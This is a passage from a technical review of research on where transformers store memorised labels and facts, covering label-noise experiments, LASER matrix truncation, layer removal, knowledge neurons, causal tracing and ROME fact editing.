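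To divide the network by neuron, Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by how wave-like they were, or by the largest effect each could have on the output, and kept the number of top neurons that worked best on a separate validation set. This improved accuracy on new sums, especially when there was little noise, but much less than filtering did. Filtering only the selected neurons also helped less than filtering all of them. Much of the rule therefore lies in neurons that also help to store exceptions, and their weights combine a wave with an irregular remainder. Similarly, the addition neuron in Du and colleagues' transformer kept its overall pattern but changed its response to particular sums.

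Most of Liu and Lu's networks have no attention layers, so experiments on them can show how feed-forward weights store wrong labels but not whether a transformer would store them in those weights. An appendix reports one test on a transformer, in which the researchers kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the unembedding.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Training sums with right labels | 100% | 98.1% |
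| Training sums with wrong labels | 100% | 36.8% |
| New sums | 76.8% | 87.8% |

The transformer had thus also learned a better version of the rule than its answers suggested, but more than a third of the wrong labels remained after filtering. The filter did not change the feed-forward or attention weights, so the result does not show which of them stored the labels.

### Few neurons per example, many layers in total

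In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) challenged earlier work suggesting that image networks memorise in their last layers. They trained networks on images of which 10% were wrongly labelled, then reset one layer at a time to its starting values and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the reset layer had been retrained without them. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce those labels.

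For one image at a time, the researchers then deleted the most influential neurons until the network's answer changed. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, they had to delete an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. (In the convolutional layers, a "neuron" was a whole channel.) The neurons were scattered over several layers, and those for mislabelled and correctly labelled images tended to be in the same layers.

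A low count shows that the wrong answer is easy to change, but it does not prove that five neurons store the label. The count would also be low if many neurons contributed and the wrong label scored only slightly higher than the right one. Maini and colleagues did show that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons. Their network, unlike an ordinary one, had some neurons reserved for particular images. They switched these neurons on only when those images came up in training, and switched them all off afterwards. Accuracy on the wrong labels dropped from 99.3% to 3.1%, and accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

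In language models, too, the memorisation of wrong labels depends on many layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks with 15% wrong labels. They then replaced layers with those of a model trained on the right labels, or reset layers and retrained them on the correctly labelled examples. Changing one layer usually made the model lose less than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to change 7 to 10 consecutive layers to undo the memorisation fully.

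This is compatible with each example having only a few influential neurons, because different examples can rely on different neurons. But each layer that Dankers and Titov replaced contained both attention and feed-forward weights, so their result doesn't separate the contributions of the two.

### Which labels a network fits first

The studies appear to disagree about the order of learning.

| Study | Task | Examples per update | Wrong labels | Order |
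|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | four-digit addition | 2,048 of 40,000 | 5% | right answers, then wrong labels |
| Baygorrea and Gomes | digit images | 256 of 60,000 | 20–80% | right answers, then wrong labels |
| Liu and Lu | addition modulo 113 | all (about 6,400) | 30% in one example | wrong labels slightly ahead of right ones, rule much later |

The disagreement is partly about what "first" means. A network can fit a correct label either by learning the rule or by memorising the example. Liu and Lu's networks memorise both correct and wrong labels first, and learn to solve new sums only much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this delay on small algorithmic datasets without wrong labels, and gave it its name.

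Whether a network learns the rule or memorises first depends partly on the task. In modular addition, the network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, with no sign that 60 is close to 61, and has to build its waves before any part of the rule works. In four-digit addition, the network can learn partial rules early. The thousands digits in Du and colleagues' task have only 16 combinations, and a table of them is enough to get the first digit of the answer right about half the time.

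Batching may explain why Liu and Lu's networks fit wrong labels slightly ahead of right ones. Liu and Lu used all the training examples in every update, and they calculate that such an update initially reduces the loss more per wrong example than per right one. Maini and colleagues' measurements show how this can happen, although they come from later in training. The 10% of images with wrong labels contributed a gradient about as large as that of the other 90%, and the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. When two gradients are equally large, an update that follows their sum reduces each group's total loss by the same amount. The mislabelled group has one-ninth as many examples, so its loss per example falls nine times as much on average.

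Liu and Lu argue that small batches weaken this effect because a change that helps fit the wrong examples in one batch rarely helps with the different ones in the next, while a change that improves the rule helps with every batch. Doshi and colleagues likewise found that smaller batches made their network more likely to give the right answer for mislabelled sums.

Liu and Lu also report that accuracy on handwritten digits is higher for wrong labels than for right ones early in training, but those figures don't show memorisation. After one update with 5% wrong labels, accuracy was 10.9% on the wrong labels and 2.9% on the right ones. A network that gives the right digit 2.9% of the time gives another digit 97.1% of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, the network will match 97.1/9, or 10.8%, of them by chance. In modular addition, chance can account for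 less than 1% accuracy on the wrong labels, so it doesn't explain their lead there.

Liu and Lu found that wrong labels had a larger lead when they were rarer, as the gradient argument predicts. In Baygorrea and Gomes' network, which learned the rule first, more wrong labels made the rule harder to learn. After five epochs, the network gave the right digit for 96% of the mislabelled images when 20% of labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong.

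Stopping training early helps if the network learns the rule before it memorises the wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels, Baygorrea and Gomes' network reached 97.3% accuracy on new images at around epoch 6, then fell to 85.5% by epoch 200 as it memorised them. On modular addition, a network memorises the sums first, so stopping early would leave it without the rule.

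## What happens when feed-forward weights are cut from a trained model

Removing the last feed-forward layer from Chen and colleagues' small transformer stopped it from predicting the noise word and left recall almost perfect. They designed the model's task to explain a puzzling result in full-sized language models. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) had found that a model answered more questions correctly after they discarded most of a single feed-forward matrix, with no further training.

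### Truncating one matrix

Sharma and colleagues call their method LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. It has four steps:

1. Pick a type of matrix, a layer and the fraction of the matrix's rank to keep.
2. Replace the matrix with a truncated version that keeps only its strongest pieces.
3. Measure accuracy on 20% of a task's examples, then restore the matrix and try another combination.
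4. Apply the best combination and report accuracy on the other 80%.

The model studied most closely was GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Each feed-forward layer has two matrices, and the standard search tests seven fractions from 1% to 90% for each matrix, so it compares 392 truncated models.

The main test was CounterFact, a set of about 20,000 facts, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, each worded in three ways. GPT-J had to give the answer as its next token. The best single change was truncating the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer to 1% of its rank or less, which raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%. Truncating several layers together raised it to 29.2%. On general text, truncating an input matrix increased perplexity only from 4.8 to 5.0.

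Truncating feed-forward matrices made GPT-J's answers worse in early layers but better from about layer 20 onwards, especially for input matrices. Attention matrices could lose much of their rank without harm, but truncating them brought little gain. This comparison of feed-forward and attention matrices comes only from CounterFact, because Sharma and colleagues searched only feed-forward matrices on their other tasks.

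On those tasks, the best layer in Llama 2 7B was always in the last quarter of the network. In RoBERTa, an older 12-layer model that fills in masked words, it was among the first four layers on five of eight tasks.

### What the discarded pieces contained

Sharma and colleagues counted how often GPT-J's training data mentions each fact's subject and answer together. Truncation raised accuracy most for the facts with the fewest mentions. For questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation, the intact model had often responded with a word such as "a", "the" or "of".

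They then did the reverse, keeping only the weak pieces of the matrix. On the same questions, the model predicted either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the matrix encodes several conflicting responses, which combine to produce a generic word.

The split between strong and weak pieces may matter less than this account implies, because other ways of weakening a late feed-forward layer also help on CounterFact. Removing the layer could also work better than leaving it intact, though not as well as truncating it. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without singular value decomposition, improved accuracy by a similar amount.

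### Tests on Pythia, Phi-3 and Llama

Chen and colleagues applied LASER to newer models. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia 1B continued with "the north of Spain". When they reduced the input matrix in the model's last feed-forward layer to 1.25% of its rank, the model continued with "Spain".

| Next token | Intact model | Truncated model | Expected if only "the" and "a" had lost ground |
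|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | 0.178 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

The last column shows what each token's probability would be if truncation only lowered "the" and "a" to their new values and the other tokens shared the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities. "Northern" and "southern" are close to these predictions, but "Spain" is 1.7 times as likely as predicted, so truncation did more than make the two common words less likely.

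Chen and colleagues also used Pythia's public checkpoints to follow this competition through training. They tested 100 sentences like the earlier one in which John gives a drink to Mary. Pythia 1B consistently predicted "the" from about step 10 to step 1,000, then began to prefer the correct name after about 2,000 steps. At step 14,000, the name was already 2.3 times as likely as "the" before truncation, which increased the ratio to 12.3. For the Madrid prompt at the same step, truncation raised the ratio of "Spain" to "the" from 0.16 to 11.3, reversing their order.

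In Pythia models of three sizes, "the" also became a top prediction after 30 different prepositions by about training step 10. The small transformer similarly learned to predict its noise word before it learned recall. In Pythia 1B, the best layer to truncate was the 11th of 16 for the names and the 16th for Madrid, so the tendency to predict "the" after a preposition may be spread over several layers.

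Chen and colleagues ran a harder test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. They truncated the output matrix of one late feed-forward layer to 2% of its rank. Each cell gives accuracy before and after truncation, in per cent.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
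| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Only Phi-3's gain with one example is large. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gains for the two Llama models could therefore be due to chance. With four or eight examples, truncation lowered every score.

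The benefit of truncation disappears once the prompt contains a few more examples, which is odd if truncation helps by removing spurious word associations, as Chen and colleagues suggest. A second worked example raised the intact Phi-3's accuracy by 16.2 points, more than truncation did with one example. Worked examples show a model how to lay out its reasoning and where to put the answer, and truncation may have partly made up for the lack of them.

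### Hidden answers or a change of format

Chen and colleagues favour the interpretation that stored word statistics mask an answer the rest of the model has already computed. Truncation may instead only change how the model responds, for example by making it give a short answer or by correcting a bias towards one label.

CounterFact cannot easily show whether truncation improves a model's recall of facts or only makes it state the answer sooner. A model that continues "Madrid is located in" with "the north of Spain" has named the right country, but a test that checks only the next token counts this as an error. Sharma and colleagues let Llama 2 generate up to ten tokens and accepted the answer anywhere among them. Truncation then raised its accuracy on CounterFact by only 2 points, from 35.6% to 37.6%. But Llama 2 is a different model from GPT-J, which improved from 51.8% to 65.9% on another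 set of Wikidata facts even with ten tokens to answer in. Truncation must therefore do more for GPT-J than remove a leading "the", although the untruncated model could also have missed some answers because it needed more than ten tokens to reach them.

Masking by common words cannot explain the gains on tasks with fixed labels, where scoring compares only the probabilities of the labels. In one of these tasks, the model classifies the subject of a short biography as "male" or "female". Truncation raised GPT-J's accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5%, its largest gain on any task. Yet its average loss on the right word also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20, so the typical probability of that word fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. These results are consistent with truncation correcting a bias towards one label.

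In another task, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, choosing between two labels. RoBERTa and GPT-J both scored 37.1% before truncation, which is worse than guessing. In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-J's score to 62.9% with a variant of LASER. The two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the intact model gave every question the same label and the truncated model always gave the other, so the 26-point gain may not reflect any reasoning.

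On the same task, GPT-J's accuracy varied widely with the examples used to choose the truncation. It scored 38.3% when Sreeram and colleagues used the usual 20% of the data, or 400 examples, and 62.6% when they used 100 random examples from that portion. On the other seven tasks, the smaller sample lowered accuracy by one point on average, mostly because the gain on a fact-checking task almost disappeared.

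Sreeram and colleagues conclude that LASER mainly adapts a model to the format of a task's prompts and answers. They reason that 100 examples are enough to find a good truncation because format repeats from one example to the next while content varies. That 100 examples are enough is weak evidence by itself, because the search compares only about 500 truncated models, and 100 examples can identify a large improvement among that many whatever its cause. The apparent switch from one label to the other supports their conclusion more strongly.

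They also tried to predict which matrices to truncate. For each piece of a matrix they computed

change in loss per unit of singular value = uᵀGv

where u and v are the piece's output and input directions and G is the gradient of the loss for the whole matrix. A positive number means that shrinking the piece should reduce the loss. Searching only the five most promising matrices matched the full search on CounterFact, but on the biographies it reached 81.0% instead of 97.5%. The large gain there depended on finding one particular matrix, in the middle of the network.

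LASER is tested on examples that were not used in the search, so its gains are not simply overfitting. But they are the best of hundreds of attempts for each task, and do not show what truncating a typical late layer would do. A fair comparison would include an equally thorough search for a good prompt for the intact model. Chen and colleagues note that the intact Pythia 1B predicts "Spain" when given the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of".

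The better prompt shows that the intact model could already retrieve the fact. Truncation shows that the discarded pieces were not needed to retrieve it and that they helped promote "the" over "Spain". This supports the idea that late feed-forward layers hold some word statistics. It does not show where the model stores the link between Madrid and Spain, which could be in the remaining pieces of the same matrix, an earlier feed-forward layer or an attention layer.

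### Removing whole layers

Engineers who want smaller, faster models have removed feed-forward and attention layers separately. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream:

importance = 1 − cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer

They removed the lowest-scoring layers of each kind without retraining and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks.

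| Model (intact accuracy) | Layers removed | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (68.2%) | 4 of 40 | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| | 8 of 40 | 61.9% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B (70.3%) | 4 of 32 | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| | 8 of 32 | 53.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-2-70B (73.9%) | 8 of 80 | 72.5% | 73.7% |
| | 16 of 80 | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| | 32 of 80 | 55.7% | 73.8% |

Size explains part of the difference. A feed-forward layer in Llama-2-13B has about twice as many parameters as an attention layer, so 8 feed-forward layers have about as many parameters as 16 attention layers. Even so, removing 16 attention layers lowers performance by only 2.1 points, compared with 6.3 for removing 8 feed-forward layers.

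*ElastiFormer*, a 2024 study of Gemma 2, found that skipping feed-forward layers damaged the model faster than removing attention heads did. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that removing a third of Llama-2-13B's attention layers lowered its average score by less than 2%.

Scores on individual benchmarks suggest that lost knowledge is not the main reason removing feed-forward layers harms a model. MMLU is an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage in the prompt. When 16 feed-forward layers were removed from Llama-2-70B, its MMLU score rose from 68.5% to 69.1%, while its BoolQ score fell from 83.8% to 53.6%. Llama-2-13B showed the same contrast with eight removed. If these layers mainly stored knowledge, MMLU scores should have fallen more than BoolQ scores.

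Knowledge could still be in the feed-forward layers that remained. The method removes deep layers first, except the last few, and keeps the layers that change the residual stream most. Without eight of its feed-forward layers, Mistral-7B lost 9 points on MMLU but almost 50 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short description. This damage is too broad to show that the model lost facts in particular.

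He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, report that attention layers look redundant even in models with random weights, so this redundancy cannot reflect anything the models learned. They attribute it partly to the small size of attention's outputs, and find that removing feed-forward layers makes it harder for a model to tell tokens apart. The difference between the effects of removing attention and feed-forward layers therefore depends on how strongly each changes the residual stream, as well as on what each stores.

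Attention is also less dispensable than the table suggests. Llama-3-8B lost only 1.8 points when 12 of its 32 attention layers were removed, but removing 16 cost it 12.2 points and lowered its MMLU score from 65.5% to 38.2%. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested a Qwen model that has 6 ordinary attention layers and 18 layers of linear attention, which needs less computation. Removing all the layers of either kind reduced its MMLU score from 49% to no more than 25%, the score expected from guessing.

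The measured effect of removing layers also depends on how a benchmark scores answers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed whole blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When they scored MMLU by the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest blocks seemed to matter. When the models had to write out their answers to the same exam, removing middle and deep blocks also caused large drops in score.

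All eight benchmarks used by He and colleagues offer a fixed set of answers, so they may miss this kind of damage. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B had to write out its working, removing any one of certain attention heads from a late layer lowered accuracy by about 60 points.

Some studies sort layers by whether removing them helps or hurts performance. *PragWorld* (2025) labels a layer "harmful" if setting its feed-forward output to zero raises accuracy on yes-or-no questions about conversations. With a limited number of questions, a layer that has no real effect on accuracy can get that label by chance.

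A layer's effect can depend on the position in the input. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) zeroed feed-forward outputs in Gemma 4, which reads both images and text, and measured the loss on 80 answers for one task.

| Feed-forward output set to zero | Loss | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.653 | – |
| layers 4–6, image positions | 1.274 | 80 |
| layers 13–15, image positions | 0.663 | 38 |
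| layers 19–21, image positions | 0.697 | 49 |
| layers 19–21, text positions | 1.331 | 80 |
| layer 20 only, image positions | 0.595 | 22 |

Layers 19 to 21 were essential at text positions and nearly dispensable at image positions. Zeroing layer 20 alone at image positions slightly improved the answers. The model does not predict words at those positions, so the improvement cannot come from suppressing a common next word like "the".

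## Locating and editing single facts

Two methods from 2021 and 2022 target single facts instead of whole matrices or layers, and much of the later work on editing language models builds on them. The original tests used models that are now old and small, with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron at the position of the blank:

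score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(t·a) dt

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, and P′ is the rate at which the probability of "Dublin" changes with that activation. Since the other neurons keep their normal activations, the score equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost by setting this neuron to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 40% normally and 30% without the neuron, the score is 0.10.

For each wording of a fact, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then discarded those shared by too few wordings. The cutoff for sharing started at 70% of wordings, and they adjusted it until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The average over 27,738 facts was 4.13, which depends as much on this procedure as on the model. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons" on average, and two facts with different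 relations shared 0.09.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The drop is partly expected, because the method selects neurons by the effect of zeroing them. The rise is better evidence that these neurons influence the answer, because the selection score doesn't measure the effect of raising activations above their normal level.

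Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the values of the fact's neurons and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they set the values of its 20 most common neurons to zero. For places of birth, this raised perplexity by 107% on that relation and by 1% on the others. Few ablations in this literature are so selective, though this one isolates a type of fact rather than a single fact.

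### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It compares three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every internal vector. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" collapses.
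3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved vector at one layer and position. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" is that vector's effect.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream to its original value at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

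Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Dai and colleagues had found that most of the neurons they identified were in the top layers. The two results need not conflict, because Dai and colleagues searched only at the blank, where the model produces its answer, so they couldn't have found a lookup at the subject's name.

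### Writing a new fact

To test their account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing the output matrix V of one feed-forward layer. It treats V as a linear associative memory. The lookup vector, a, is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, so the layer's output there is V·a. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

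1. Average the activations over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". This gives a.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix:

   new V = V + (v − V·a)(C⁻¹a)ᵀ / (aᵀC⁻¹a)

The matrix C records how strongly the neurons fire, alone and together, on Wikipedia text. Using C shifts the change towards neurons that fire less on other text. Multiplying the new V by a gives exactly v, so the layer now returns the Paris vector for the Space Needle.

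Suppose the layer has two neurons, both with activation 1 for the Space Needle, and that their average squared activations on other text are 4 and 1. If the two neurons never fire together on other text, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then applies 20% of the change to the first neuron's value and 80% to the second's. If the output must change from (0, 2) to (2, 0), the first value changes by (0.4, −0.4) and the second by (1.6, −1.6). Text that activates only the first neuron, which is the more active one on other text, is barely affected.

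Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test such edits. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new, false answer became more probable than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects, which an edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
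| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons hardly worked in this model. Fine-tuning changed the fact but damaged related ones, while ROME largely succeeded in changing only the intended fact. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. The edit left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged.

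Meng and colleagues also repeated the edit at every layer and at several token positions. Edits carried over to new wordings best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. When they edited late attention layers instead, the model repeated the new answer but did not apply it more widely. They took the agreement between tracing and editing as evidence of where the model stores facts.

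ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many at once by spreading the changes over several layers. PMET and AlphaEdit are later variants. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) points out that all of these methods depend on assumptions about how a model's weights store facts.

### Tracing does not show where to edit

The agreement Meng and colleagues found is between averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, a fact traced to layer 17 should be easier to change at that layer than a fact traced to layer 5. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by applying ROME at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model outputs correctly.

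Tracing results predicted almost nothing about whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

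Tracing had little variation to explain, because at every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. Most of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on new wordings or similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods or GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer despite noise on the subject. Across all of these, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

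Hase and colleagues credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token, where edits work best on average. They think tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, which need not be where editing can change the answer.

Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, editing should work about equally well throughout the middle of the network, as it did. In that case, a successful edit at layer 18 is no evidence that the old fact was stored there. Some users now skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and accepted an editing toolkit's default layer.

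### Neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which BERT has to choose between "that" and "those". The method found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. By the usual measures, these patterns were as concentrated in a few neurons as facts are, and the neurons were in the same top layers.

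Setting the plural neuron to zero also made words that the search had not included, such as "both" and "several", less likely. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" that don't amount to knowledge.

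Their other objection is that the effects are small. Zeroing these neurons changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of sentences. For facts, they cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Evidently, a few neurons can shift the probabilities while the rest of the network still determines the answer.

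That weakens the claim that about four neurons hold a fact. The grammar result does less to weaken the wider claim that feed-forward layers store facts, since the same kind of layer can hold both facts and word patterns. Whether a stored link between "Ireland" and "Dublin" counts as "knowledge" depends partly on how the word is defined.

### Facts, wordings or subjects

If a few neurons hold a fact, the model's answer to a question about it should depend on those neurons however the question is worded. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by finding the neurons for each wording separately. Its consistency score is the number of neurons found for at least two wordings, divided by the number found for at least one.

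Three methods of locating neurons all classed the same 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B as inconsistent, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold chosen for consistency. But even among the consistent facts in Llama 3, only 16% to 19% of the neurons were shared by more than one wording of a fact. For the inconsistent facts, the average was 3%.

They then tried to erase inconsistent facts from Llama 3 by zeroing weights. Higher scores are better in the first three columns.

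| Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high, stable scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording left the others almost untouched, and erasing the neurons for all of them damaged the whole model. Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that, for such facts, neurons are specific to the query rather than the fact. However, the last row shows that choosing neurons that scored well across wordings achieved most of the effect on other wordings with little damage, so even "inconsistent" facts seem to rely on some shared neurons.

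They propose amending the knowledge-neuron thesis to include attention's role in selecting the right neurons. As evidence, they weakened the strongest attention scores, which made a query's own neurons less active but had little effect on other neurons. This confirms that attention supplies information the query's neurons need, but it doesn't rule out that attention also stores part of the fact.

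*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), a more recent defence, ties neurons to subjects. It uses questions about many attributes of one person or thing, whereas Dai and colleagues used rewordings of a single fact. It often finds a few neurons in early layers that act as an access point to the model's information about that subject, "though not for every entity". Such a neuron may respond to mentions of Ireland without storing the name of its capital.

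These findings could describe different steps of the same process. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) separates neurons that directly promote the answer from earlier ones that activate them, and notes that most comparable methods find only the first kind. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a philosophical paper, is similarly modest about knowledge neurons, calling them "local points of causal exposure" in a distributed structure. This view fits most of the evidence, but accepting it means giving up the original idea that a handful of neurons contains the fact.

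### Edits that do not spread

ROME did well on new wordings in CounterFact, but those wordings always keep the subject's exact name. ROME's lookup vector comes from the last token of that name. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer". When they replaced the subject, "toothache", with "tooth pain", the model still recommended a dentist. The new words presumably produced activations that didn't match the edited entry.

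They also tested whether edits work in reverse. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government", and it still called Rome the capital of Italy. In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edits succeeded at least 96% of the time with the original wording, but much less often with synonyms and reversed statements.

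The reverse test is demanding. Italy is not part of the edit, yet the model passes only if it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". Meng and colleagues had also reported that ROME works in only one direction, and took this to mean that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reversed sentence. If so, a one-way edit matches how the model stores facts, and the failure is due more to the model than to ROME.

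Edits also often fail to change the conclusions that should follow from them. Niu and colleagues cite an example from Yao and colleagues (2023), in which an edit changes the engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model's answer about which city he studied in should then change from Dublin to Boston. Across the methods tested, edits succeeded about 90% of the time on simple rewordings but only about 50% on questions like this. An edit changes one way the model reaches the old answer, but others can remain because pretraining may have presented the same fact in many contexts.

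### Differences between model families

The main tracing studies used GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models from four families, using 100 facts the models could recall. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect.

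A second test gave a different result. The researchers restored a clean vector at the subject but held either the attention layer or the feed-forward layer at its noisy output, choosing the layers where the effects had been most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect was lost.

| Model | Larger early effect in tracing | Lost with attention held | Lost with feed-forward held |
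|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | feed-forward | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | feed-forward | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | attention | none | 84% |

By this test, feed-forward layers are essential in all four models. Choe and colleagues consider the test unreliable for attention, because information can reach the same position through other attention layers. They therefore ran a third test, in which they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive attention or feed-forward layers at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were plausible attributes of the subject. Zeroing early attention layers lowered this count substantially in the Qwen-based models, and zeroing early feed-forward layers did so in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B.

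Early attention in Qwen may help identify the subject, whose properties feed-forward layers then look up. This would explain all three results, because restoring attention would give those layers a clean input and blocking it would remove that input. The pattern persisted when Choe and colleagues used subjects with one-token names, so the need to assemble names from several tokens can't fully explain it.

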